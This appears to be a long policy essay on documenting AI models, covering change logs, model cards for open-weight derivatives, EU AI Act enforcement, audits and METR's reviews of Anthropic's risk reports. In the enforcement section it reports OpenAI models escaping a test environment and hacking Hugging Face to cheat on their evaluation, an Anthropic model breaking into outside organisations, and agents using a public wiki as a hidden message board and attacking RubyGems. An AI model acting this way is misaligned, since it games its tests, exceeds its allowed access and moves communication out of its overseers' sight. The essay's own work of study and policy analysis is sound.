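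| **Component** | The company changes a prompt, filter, database, tool or routing rule | Log the change within a fixed time |

The component trigger is the easiest to apply because it requires no judgement about importance. The other two need numbers, which are hard to choose, and Abraham and Bucknall offer theirs only as illustrations. If B's product gets 88% of notes right, two tests on different sets of 400 notes could differ by 4.5 points through chance alone. A two-point trigger would go off about four times in ten when nothing had changed. To cut false alarms to one in twenty, B would need about 2,000 notes per test. It could use fewer by reusing the same notes in each test, but it might then tune the product to them.

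Small changes also add up. Five updates that each lower the product's score by one point would never set off a three-point trigger, although together they would reduce the score from 88% to 83%. B should therefore compare each version with the last one it fully tested and documented.

Vague wording can cover changes nobody foresaw. Abraham and Bucknall also acknowledge that companies can learn to do well on a fixed set of prompts while their models' behavior drifts on others. A law could use exact triggers as a minimum and keep a general duty to report material changes that the triggers miss.

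### Reports on a schedule

A company can also report at regular intervals, whether or not it thinks anything important has changed. *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) proposes such reports for foundation models, based on those that social media companies publish about government requests and the posts they remove.

Bommasani and colleagues want companies' transparency reports on foundation models to follow six principles. Each report should put everything in one place, have a clear structure and explain its figures to non-experts. Someone other than the company should choose the contents, every company should use the same format, and each figure should come with the method behind it. Social media companies' transparency reports have mostly followed the first three principles but not the others. For the contents, Bommasani and colleagues use the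 100 indicators of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which most of them helped to create.

A model card describes one model, often by answering open-ended questions. Meta's card for Llama 2 has most of the headings that Mitchell and colleagues recommended, but leaves several of the questions under them unanswered. A periodic report covers narrower questions and repeats them in each edition, so readers can see a trend. It also includes information that doesn't exist when a model is released, such as how often the company enforced its rules.

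Requiring companies to answer fixed questions can bring out facts they would be unlikely to volunteer. When EU law first required large platforms to report in this way, X disclosed that it had more than 2,000 content moderators whose main language was English, and at most two each for Dutch, Italian and Polish.

Companies can stop publishing voluntary reports. Bommasani and colleagues describe a steep decline in new reports from major social media platforms after 2021. Outsiders also need a way to check the reports. Bernard (2024), in *Constructing Transparency Reporting for AI Foundation Models*, points out that outsiders could rarely check social media companies' reports, and expects the same for AI unless laws require audits or independent access.

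Scheduled reports are also too infrequent to replace a change log. At the pace of DeepSeek's releases, a report every six months would cover about three different models under one name. American financial rules require listed companies to file both annual and quarterly reports and a separate notice when something sudden happens, such as a bankruptcy. A model's developer could likewise log each change as it happens and use the periodic report for totals and trends.

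### Copies and their documents

The developer of a downloadable model can keep a perfect change log and still have no influence over the copies. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* traces the descendants of one IBM model, Granite 3.1, on Hugging Face. The original had 18 direct descendants, five fine-tuned and 13 compressed. Two of the fine-tuned models had descendants of their own, and by the time of the 2025 study the family had 147 members across five generations.

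When a parent model and its derivative both have model cards, the derivative's card is about half as long on average. About 30% of derivative models have cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated". A short card may still be adequate if it names the parent model and links to a full description of it.

*Visible but Not Yet Curatable* (Lu, Qian and Jin, 2026) examined 191,375 model pages on Hugging Face in May 2026, using searches aimed at small and derived models. Only 53.5% of the pages named a parent model, and 46.8% had a licence tag.

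Legal conditions get lost too. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* compared about 320,000 pairs of parent and offspring models and found that 15% of pairs listed different licences, mostly with a restrictive licence changed to a permissive one. Google's Gemma licence, for example, requires anyone who passes on a modified version to include the original agreement, but when an offspring's licence differs, it is most often a standard open-source licence with no such condition. A company that relies on the licence listed for the copy could break the original terms without knowing it. The risk may be growing, because licences with rules on acceptable use are replacing unrestricted ones by share of downloads, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence*.

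Lu and colleagues propose a minimum record of seven fields: what kind of model it is, what form its files take, how it relates to any research paper, how it relates to its parent model, how strong the evidence for that is, what else the developer released, and the licence. Platforms and uploaders would maintain most of these. Authors and libraries would help with the links to papers and the strength of the evidence.

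The relationship field is especially useful because a page that mentions Llama could be describing a compressed copy of Llama, a model trained on Llama's answers, or one that only scored higher than Llama on a test. Lu and colleagues designed the record for librarians, however, so it contains nothing about how the model behaves.

### A safety card for open-weight models

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) offer a much fuller template in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*. They first examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Of these, 498 had a card, 425 had a licence and 376 had a card with safety-related content, but only 106 had an acceptable use policy, which lists what users must not do with the model. The more popular models among the 500 didn't have fuller safety documentation.

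The figure of 376 is probably too high, because it appears to be based on keyword matches. The keyword list for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers includes any word beginning with "capabilit", so a card that mentions "reasoning capabilities" would count.

Chae and colleagues are most concerned about what they call heritage. This covers the parent model and also any model that generated training data or graded the new model's answers, which users can't find out unless the developer tells them. Their template has these sections:

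| Section | What the developer records |
|---|---|
| **0. Scope** | What the card covers, and that it is no guarantee of safety |
| **1. Identity** | Version, type, parameter count, range of training compute, tools the model can use, intended and discouraged uses |
| **2. Heritage** | Parent model and exact version; merging or further training; other models that shaped it, and how; synthetic data; data sources and copyright |
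| **3. Alignment** | Each stage of training that shaped its behaviour; whether people or a model gave the feedback; adversarial testing |
| **4. Safety behaviour** | Responses to harmful requests made directly, indirectly, through role play or over several turns; medical, legal, self-harm and child-safety checks; bias; how easily others can remove the safeguards |
| **5. Benchmarks** | Safety scores and methods (optional) |
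| **6. Gaps** | Known failures, and what nobody has tested |
| **7. Derivatives** | A warning that the results apply only to this release, with advice on what to retest |
| **8. Related documents** | The use policy and licence, whether they agree with the card, and a contact for safety concerns |

The template assumes that nobody controls or monitors who uses the model, that people will alter and repost it several times, and that documents will get lost or go out of date along the way. Modifiers may therefore refer to the parent's card but not copy it word for word. They must add their changes to the heritage section and repeat the safety tests after "significant modifications". Chae and colleagues don't define "significant" either, but they recommend at least a spot check after any fine-tuning.

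Section 2 is the best part of the template because the person who fine-tuned a model nearly always knows its parent and can write it down in a minute. Section 4 takes far more work and requires training that several of Tang and colleagues' interviewees lacked. It would also miss what matters most to Company B's customers, because the medical questions cover whether a model avoids giving diagnoses and refers people to professionals, but not whether the model leaves an allergy out of a summary.

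Chae and colleagues anticipate the objection that compulsory disclosures, such as privacy notices, often fail to inform anyone. They reply that a model card's readers are mostly technical people who can use the information. This reply is fair for B, but less so for the hospital. Chae and colleagues don't yet have evidence that fuller cards reduce misuse, and they propose studies to test this.

Chae and colleagues also want the licence to include the use policy. Apache 2.0, the most common licence in their sample, lets people use a model for anything, so a separate list of forbidden uses has little legal force. For example, most of Alibaba's Qwen models have an Apache licence, but the company's website has a usage policy that the model cards don't mention. Chae and colleagues drafted a revised Apache licence with the policy attached. In the EU, though, a developer that adopted it might lose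 an exemption for open-source models and have to produce more documentation.

### The EU's open-source exemption

The AI Act excuses some open models from part of its documentation duties. According to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, the licence must be free and open-source, the developer must not monetise the model, and its parameters, architecture and usage information must be public. The licence must let people use, change and pass on the model without restrictions on use, so a list of forbidden uses could disqualify the model.

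A developer that meets the conditions doesn't have to prepare the technical file for the authorities or the information for companies like B. The law firm Freshfields notes that the exemption also covers Article 54's requirement that developers outside the EU appoint a representative there. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The EU's July 2026 amendments don't seem to have changed this, since according to the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* they rolled back nothing already in force.

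The exemption never applies to systemic-risk models. Company A doesn't qualify now because its licence forbids some commercial uses. If it switched to Apache 2.0 and charged nothing, it would qualify. If it then trained the model on another 9 trillion tokens, the total compute would pass 10^25 FLOP and A would lose the exemption. It would also take on the extra duties for systemic-risk models, which the European Commission confirms apply to open-source models too. A model can therefore gain or lose the exemption without changing its name, which is one more reason to record the licence and total compute for each version.

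One reason for the exemption is that outsiders can examine an open model for themselves, and another is that volunteers and small laboratories can't handle much paperwork. The first reason is weaker because the parameters don't show which tests A ran or which of them the model failed, and under the exemption A wouldn't have to tell B.

### The AI Act on Hugging Face

Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026), in *Studying AI Act Mentions*, looked for signs that the AI Act has affected the people who post models. They collected the public Hugging Face pages created up to 2 September 2026, a month after the EU could begin fining model providers. The data include about 4.2 million cards for models, datasets and demonstration apps, over a million discussions, and more than 70 million descriptions of file changes.

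They searched all this for the AI Act's name, abbreviation and number, and two people sorted the matches by hand, agreeing on 96% of them. Many matches were false, partly because abbreviations like "AIA" have other meanings ("AIA" is also the code for Arosi, a language of the Solomon Islands). The Act was actually mentioned in 1,394 cards, 41 discussions and 132 descriptions of changes. About one model card in 2,000 mentions it.

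About 81% of these cards make only a short statement about compliance or responsibility, for example that users in the EU must follow the law themselves. These statements seldom explain how anyone complied. In the discussions, 15 threads alleged that somebody had broken the Act, but one user started ten of them, and others reported that user for spam in three.

Nine cards include a claim that the Act doesn't apply. One owner argued that the Act covers only models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP. That number comes from the European Commission's guidelines, not the Act, though the mistake is understandable because the Commission's own summary presents the figure as a simple rule. The owner may have been right that the duties for general-purpose models didn't apply, but Mojica-Hanke and colleagues add that a small model can still fall under other parts of the Act, depending on how people use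 it.

They conclude that current compliance documentation isn't good enough. Their counts are weak evidence for this. Most people on Hugging Face probably have no duty to document anything under the Act, because many models there are too small, too specialised or too lightly modified. A developer can also publish a training-data summary without naming the law, and the search covered only English. The study does show that people on the site rarely mention the Act, and that some who do are guessing.

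### What hosting platforms could do

Mojica-Hanke and colleagues want platforms to check automatically whether a model needs documentation under the Act and to provide templates for it. More generally, a platform could require documentation, copy it from the parent model or generate it.

Requiring documentation can get more people to provide it. On Hugging Face, a demonstration app won't run without a card containing its settings, and 99.5% of apps have one, compared with only 66% of models, for which cards are optional. But a requirement guarantees only that a file exists, and people in a hurry will fill it with whatever the platform accepts.

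Requiring proper cards would also create a lot of unpaid work. About a million models on the site have no card. In the experiment by Liang and colleagues, writing a good one took about 40 minutes, so documenting them all would take about 680,000 hours, or roughly 400 years of full-time work. Much of that time would be spent documenting experiments and abandoned projects that hardly anyone will download. Some volunteers would probably stop sharing their models, or move to a site with fewer rules.

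Inheriting documentation from a parent model takes volunteers almost no work. If B names A's model as the parent, the platform can show A's architecture, training data and licence conditions on B's page. Linking to this information is better than copying it, because A's corrections then also appear on B's page. Fine-tuning may have made A's test results wrong for B's model, so the platform should label them as results for the parent. Otherwise, some readers will assume that B's model has passed tests that were never run on it.

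The platform also has to know which model is the parent. It could ask the uploader and check the answer by comparing the model's parameters with those of known models. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* develops a method of this kind. These comparisons can be wrong, so the uploader should be able to correct the result.

Generated documentation is reliable when it comes from records. Fine-tuning software can record on the card which file it started from, which dataset it read and how long it ran. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues suggest that language models could also help add missing information. That is riskier, because a language model can easily write a convincing paragraph about limitations that nobody investigated, which would be worse than leaving the section blank.

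A sensible minimum for every upload would be the parent model, the type of change, the licence and a hash, most of which the platform can fill in itself. The platform could ask for more documentation once a model becomes popular or a company starts selling it. Chae and colleagues suggest rewarding well-documented models with badges and better placement, and removing models repeatedly linked to misuse. Rewards seem fairer to volunteers than penalties, as long as the platform checks the content of the card as well as its length.

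The platform already has the files, so it could also run a short set of safety tests on popular derivatives and publish the results beside the parent model's. This would cost money, but the platform may soon have a wealthy owner. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues cite a news report that Nvidia said in September 2026 it would buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion. For other derivatives, the platform could state on the model's page that nobody has tested the model since its last change. A company like B would then know that it had to run the tests itself before selling anything to a hospital.

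## What regulators and outside reviewers do

Suppose Company B reruns A's safety tests and reports that its product passed. The hospital still has to decide whether to believe B. Regulators and outside reviewers can help by writing the template that companies fill in, demanding to see the records, checking whether the records are true, and producing information that a company can't or won't produce. These jobs take different skills, since a committee can write a decent template without seeing a model, but checking a score requires someone who can run a test.

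Companies that write their own templates don't agree on the headings. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) found 947 different section names in the documents for five leading models and 100 model cards from Hugging Face. Information about how to use a model appeared under 97 of them. The paper proposes a shared core of 20 to 30 fields in a format that software can read. A government is well placed to impose such a template, but it will achieve little if companies can skip the awkward parts, as they did with the list of domains in the EU's summary of training data.

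### The EU's first requests for information

The AI Office has been able to demand missing information from providers since 2 August 2026. For a year before that, it could only hold informal talks with them, which it calls technical compliance dialogues. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, it still prefers to start with these talks and uses its formal powers only when they aren't enough.

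*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes the European Commission's powers under the AI Act. Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and information, and Article 92 lets it test a model or have someone else test it. Under Article 93, it can order a provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, usually after a dialogue in which the provider can offer commitments. Article 101 covers fines.

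Press accounts give several dates for the first formal requests, mostly because they describe different events:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 August | The AI Office's enforcement powers take effect |
| 24 August | The AI Office sends its first formal requests |
| 26 August | The Commission confirms the requests to the press |
| 1 September | The Commission discusses them at a midday briefing |
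| 14 October | Euronews reports requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in the summer |
| November | The press reports further questions to both companies |

The date of 24 August comes from Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. His firm represents model providers in the EU, so he is likely to have seen a request. The date also fits an interview two days later in which Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv that the Commission had used its powers for the first time that week (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) links the news to 1 September, but that was the day of the briefing.

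The requests covered safety and copyright. On safety, the Commission asked how developers stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. On copyright, it asked how companies comply with EU rules. Virkkunen said these questions went to developers that had not published a training-data summary or had not answered informal requests.

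Reports differ on who received which questions. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests about safety, security and training. Euractiv applies the figure of more than 30 only to copyright questions, and reports that safety questions went to some developers of the most advanced models. Mätzler's account of a general request, with additional questions for providers of systemic-risk models, probably explains the difference.

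The AI Office titled the document "Simple request for information". If A ignored one, the Commission could send a second request and then fine A for not answering, according to Euractiv. It could also fine A for a false, incomplete or misleading answer. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, points out that refusing a request is itself an offence, so the Commission wouldn't have to prove that A had broken any other rule.

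The maximum fine is 3% of turnover for companies with a turnover above €500 million, and €15 million for smaller ones. A developer with a turnover of €40 million could in principle be fined more than a third of its turnover, though the Commission has to keep fines proportionate. WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's blog, advises providers to make sure their documents are complete and consistent with one another, and to decide in advance who will answer a request.

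### OpenAI, Anthropic and the summer incidents

The first requests mostly went to companies that were not already talking to the AI Office. In September the Commission would not say whether OpenAI and Anthropic had received one. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) describes how two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment in July and hacked Hugging Face to cheat on their own evaluation. This appears to be the incident that OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra mentions without explaining. By September, an Anthropic model had also gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

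According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays the Euronews report, the AI Office sent requests about these incidents after it judged the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Virkkunen spoke more generally at the time, listing security, external evaluation and the monitoring of use. The August requests cover the same subjects, so the two accounts may partly overlap. Legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents.

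The questions then became more specific. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a report that the Commission had asked both companies how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices since. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

These are good questions, and no standard form would have contained all of them, but the Commission depends on the companies for the answers. On 7 September it confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report on another incident, in which its agents used an Austrian wiki as a message board. The Commission would not say when the report had arrived, though providers of systemic-risk models must report serious incidents without undue delay. On 11 September, outside researchers with no legal powers published evidence that in May OpenAI's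 agents had attacked RubyGems, a library of shared software.

As of early December 2026, the Commission does not seem to have announced a fine, order or formal finding against any provider. Four months is a short time for a legal investigation, so this is weak evidence of how strict the Commission will be. There is some sign of movement on training data summaries. The AI Accountability Lab has graded 25 more since early August, but its list of missing ones has more than doubled.

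### Where to send a complaint

The AI Office opened three reporting channels in August to help it learn what to investigate. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* describes who can use each one.

Article 89 of the AI Act lets downstream providers complain about the makers of the models they build on. Suppose company B builds on company A's model, asks A for its test results, hears nothing for months, and can't meet its own legal duties without them. B's complaint has to describe the facts, name the rule it thinks A broke, and give its reasons. This works well when A ignored a request, but badly when A's answer is false, because B would need evidence from inside A. A complaint also can't help B get information that A never had to give it, such as the languages in A's training data.

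B may hesitate to complain about A, a supplier it depends on. The AI Office promises confidentiality, but if B is the only customer that asked for a particular test, A can easily guess who complained. A trade association that collected complaints from many small firms could reduce this risk.

The whistleblower tool is for people who work with providers. An engineer at a provider might know that the company had trained a model on its own test questions. Even a well-completed form would not reveal this to the AI Office, so a tool like this may be one of the most useful checks on whether records are true.

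The public complaint tool covers only AI systems that the AI Office supervises, such as a chatbot from the company that trained the underlying model, or a system built into a very large online platform. The patient whose note left out an allergy would have to complain about B to a national authority instead. The Commission warns that enforcement depends on member states designating such authorities and giving them enough resources.

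The AI Office's resources are limited too. Stan reported in July that its evaluation unit has 36 people, roughly one for each company that received a request in August. The Office can also call on a panel of 60 independent scientists and has appointed an Oxford computer scientist, Alessandro Abate, as lead scientific adviser. By 10 September, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was also testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Even so, a unit of this size will have to choose a few models to examine closely and take most other records on trust.

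### Audits, filing and approval

Other governments have divided the work differently, or are considering it:

| Law or proposal | Role of the government or outside reviewer | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act** | Demands records; can test models and order changes | In force |
| **Illinois SB 315** | Independent auditors examine large frontier developers every year | Signed; audits start in 2028 |
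| **China's filing rules** | The regulator reviews a service before the public can use it | In force |
| **FRONTIER Act** (US) | A federal regulator evaluates models and can block dangerous ones, without binding safety standards | Proposed |
| **MONITOR Act** (US) | A federal regulator must approve an advanced model before release | Proposed |
| **SAFE AI Act** (US) | Government evaluators work inside AI companies | Discussion draft |

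The Illinois law is the first in any American state to require such audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). California and New York mainly require companies to publish documents and report incidents. An annual audit gives somebody a reason to read those documents and compare them with what the company does. But an auditor who comes once a year will mostly examine models that customers have stopped using. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-6 Astra in September and replaced it as its newest flagship eleven weeks later. Auditors could still check longer-lasting practices, such as whether the company keeps test logs and follows its own rules.

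China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require a company to carry out a security assessment and file with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, before launching a public service that could influence opinion or mobilise people. The company assesses itself, but the file includes material that officials can use for their own checks, such as its test questions, its list of blocked keywords and its rules for labelling data. A company that builds on a model already filed has a lighter procedure, and must display the model's name and filing number in its product. This display rule would be worth copying in Europe, because B's patients there have no simple way to learn that A's model drafted their notes.

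The rest of the Chinese system is less worth copying. Its definition of a safe answer includes political obedience, and officials who can stop a launch can enforce that too. A filing also describes the model as it was at launch, so the regulator needs a rule for later updates, which raises the same problem with "significant" changes.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, compares the three American proposals. All of them would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would have the clearest effect on documentation, because a company that needs approval has to answer the regulator's questions. It could also delay useful models while officials work through a backlog of documents. The SAFE AI Act would let evaluators watch the work as it happens,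 including tests that go badly and are left out of the system card. But it is still a draft, and most of its measures would start only 18 months after it became law.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The best evidence about outside checking comes from METR, a non-profit research group that evaluates advanced AI. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues in eight numbered claims that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models is low. Two of the claims are that Anthropic's models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from the kinds of misalignment the company considers most likely. The report also includes a review by Claude, which can hardly count as independent because Claude is Anthropic's own model.

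METR's staff reviewed this argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relatively lightweight. They worked only from the internal version of the report, ran no tests on the models for the review, and did not have the wider access that Anthropic later gave METR. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but removed nothing. METR made small wording changes after Anthropic's comments and kept its conclusions.

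The reviewers' best guess was that the risk from Anthropic's models as of July was indeed low. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. This is weak reassurance, since the next model will be more capable. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

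The public version of the report omits some examples that METR could read. Those examples led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Although the public version contains no false statements, anyone who read only that version would therefore have formed too favourable an impression of the monitoring.

An earlier review found a simpler kind of mistake in Anthropic's February report, which cited a survey of how staff used its models as evidence that the risk from automated research was very low. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", and that the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to show much anyway. Other evidence, including its own tests, still led METR to agree that the risk was very low, but it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. A regulator who checked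 only whether the conclusion was correct would have approved a report that didn't support it.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it was giving METR better access, with six METR staff able to use its internal tools almost as freely as its own risk team. It also said it would have no veto over the publication of their risk analysis (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*). Anthropic could still redact confidential information, but METR could disclose any redactions and say whether the missing material mattered.

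The first results came out on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Readers of Anthropic's report would want to know about that disagreement, and only someone with internal data could have raised it with much authority.

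In the companion assessment, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), this access came with limits on what METR could publish. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. METR was free to publish its broad conclusions about risk, and it lists the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently. The public can't check METR's interpretation without seeing that evidence.

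### Scoring documents automatically

Close reading of this kind is slow, and there are far more models than reviewers. Mamirov and colleagues tried the opposite approach and had software score the documents for 50 models. The scorecard gives 25% of the marks to safety evaluation, 20% to critical risks such as weapons and cyberattacks, and 15% each to basic details and training data. The other 25% covers uses, inputs and outputs, hardware and risk mitigation. (They describe it as having 23 subsections, but their table of weights lists 36.)

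For each item, the software searches the web for anything the developer has published about it. Three language models then label the result as detailed, merely mentioned or absent, and the software uses the majority label. Scoring all 50 models cost less than $3. At that price, a regulator could rerun the search every week and notice when a company deleted a page.

The 50 models scored worst on deceptive behaviour, hallucinations and child safety. Of the 200 marks available in each area (four per model), they lost 148, 124 and 116 respectively. xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored around 80% on the scorecard, while most providers scored below 60%.

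The figure for xAI should make readers cautious, because the company scored 14 out of 100 in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index. The lists differ a great deal, since the index covers data workers, energy and market share, while the Atlas gives credit for the safety topics that large laboratories like to write about. Mamirov and colleagues also don't describe any comparison with human scorers, so the error rate is unknown. Taking the majority of the three language models' answers can't correct for a document that the search misses, because all three read the same search results and will mark the item absent. If each model were instead wrong one time in ten, independently of the others, the majority would be wrong only about 3% of the time.

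A more basic limit is that the software scores how complete the documents are, not how accurate they are. In its original card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic stated exactly which puzzle questions it had trained on, and the statement was wrong. It would still have received full marks for detail. If A reports in its card that its model got 88% of ward notes right, a program can confirm that A gives a number, a method and a margin of error, but it can't detect whether A tried three sets of notes and published the best result.

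Mamirov and colleagues expect the scorecard to be hard for companies to game, because vague statements score lower than specific ones. That may have been reasonable in 2025, but companies can now use a language model to write as many specific-sounding paragraphs as they like. Automatic scoring seems most useful for finding missing information. The AI Office can use it to identify which of 80 training-data summaries lack a list of domains, which would save its small staff a lot of reading.

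### Self-reports or outside tests?

Companies have a good case for doing most of the work themselves. They know their models best, they have the computing power to run large tests, and they can start months before release.

But the people who know a model best tend to share blind spots, as the miscounted survey suggests. Outsiders can also compare companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. No company could have done this, because its rivals would not have shown it the information.

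In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues that talk of "auditing" is premature, and doubts that anyone has enough expertise yet to do it. An accountant checks standardised claims by settled methods, but AI companies don't make standardised claims about losing control of a model, and there is no agreed way to measure the risk. A reviewer can therefore offer little more than a personal judgement. Cotra would rather have companies publish the evidence, so that many people can argue about it and develop better methods.

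This argument is persuasive about whether a model is safe, but it applies much less to ordinary facts. Even without a settled science of AI risk, an auditor can check how many survey answers came back, whether A tested the file it released, or whether a test set was in the training data. A law could require audits of these facts now and leave overall risk open to public debate.

Such audits needn't be expensive. An outside doctor could regrade 50 of A's 400 summaries in about four hours, at five minutes each. If A had marked 40 of the 400 wrongly, a random 50 would have less than a 1% chance of including none of them. If it had marked only eight wrongly, the doctor would miss them all about a third of the time, but eight wrong marks would change the score by two points at most. Small random checks are therefore likely to catch the errors that matter most to a buyer, but finding a test that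 A ran and never mentioned requires access to the company's logs.

Reviewers also need to be independent, and critics doubt that METR is. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not a meaningful check. Gyges quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. An accountant with such ties would probably have to step aside. METR is small, and Anthropic can end its access at any time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the officials bank regulators place inside banks. Gyges rejects the comparison because those officials have legal authority.

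METR has shown some independence as a reviewer. In October it published a harsh review that Anthropic could have stopped, and in November it published a disagreement about the warning threshold. But the public sees only the reviews that companies allow to appear, and reviewers who want to be invited back may soften their criticism without being asked. Gyges is right that access should not depend on the goodwill of the company under review. A law could guarantee access and require companies to pay into a common fund, so that no company chose or paid its own reviewer.

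Government testers have legal authority, but companies can influence them too, including by shaping the rules. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a leaked bill that Anthropic had drafted for Congress and that would have overridden much state law. Governments also have interests of their own. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks (*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, Lawfare, October 2026). A regulator with that much power should have to publish its reasons.

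Secrecy is the hardest problem because better access tends to come with more of it. The October reviewers saw one document and published everything they wrote, while the November reviewers saw far more and had to leave out most of their best evidence. Some of this is unavoidable, and Anthropic's worry about helping rivals move faster is also a safety concern. But the company shouldn't have the final say on what to remove. METR's terms already let it state when a conclusion depends on redacted material. A regulator could go further by reading the redacted parts and rejecting any redaction that hides a weakness without protecting a real secret. In March, METR (2026) read the redacted passages of an earlier Anthropic report and judged them against four criteria, but it had no power to overrule the company.

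The signatories of an open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, complain that the AI Act's most demanding duties still depend on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. The largest laboratories are the right place to begin, since the greatest dangers are there. But a model like A's, which is below the systemic-risk threshold, may never receive a visit from METR or a test by the AI Office. Because anyone can download A's model, a university hospital or a national health agency could rerun A's published tests and post the results without A's permission, as long as A has published the prompts and grading rules.
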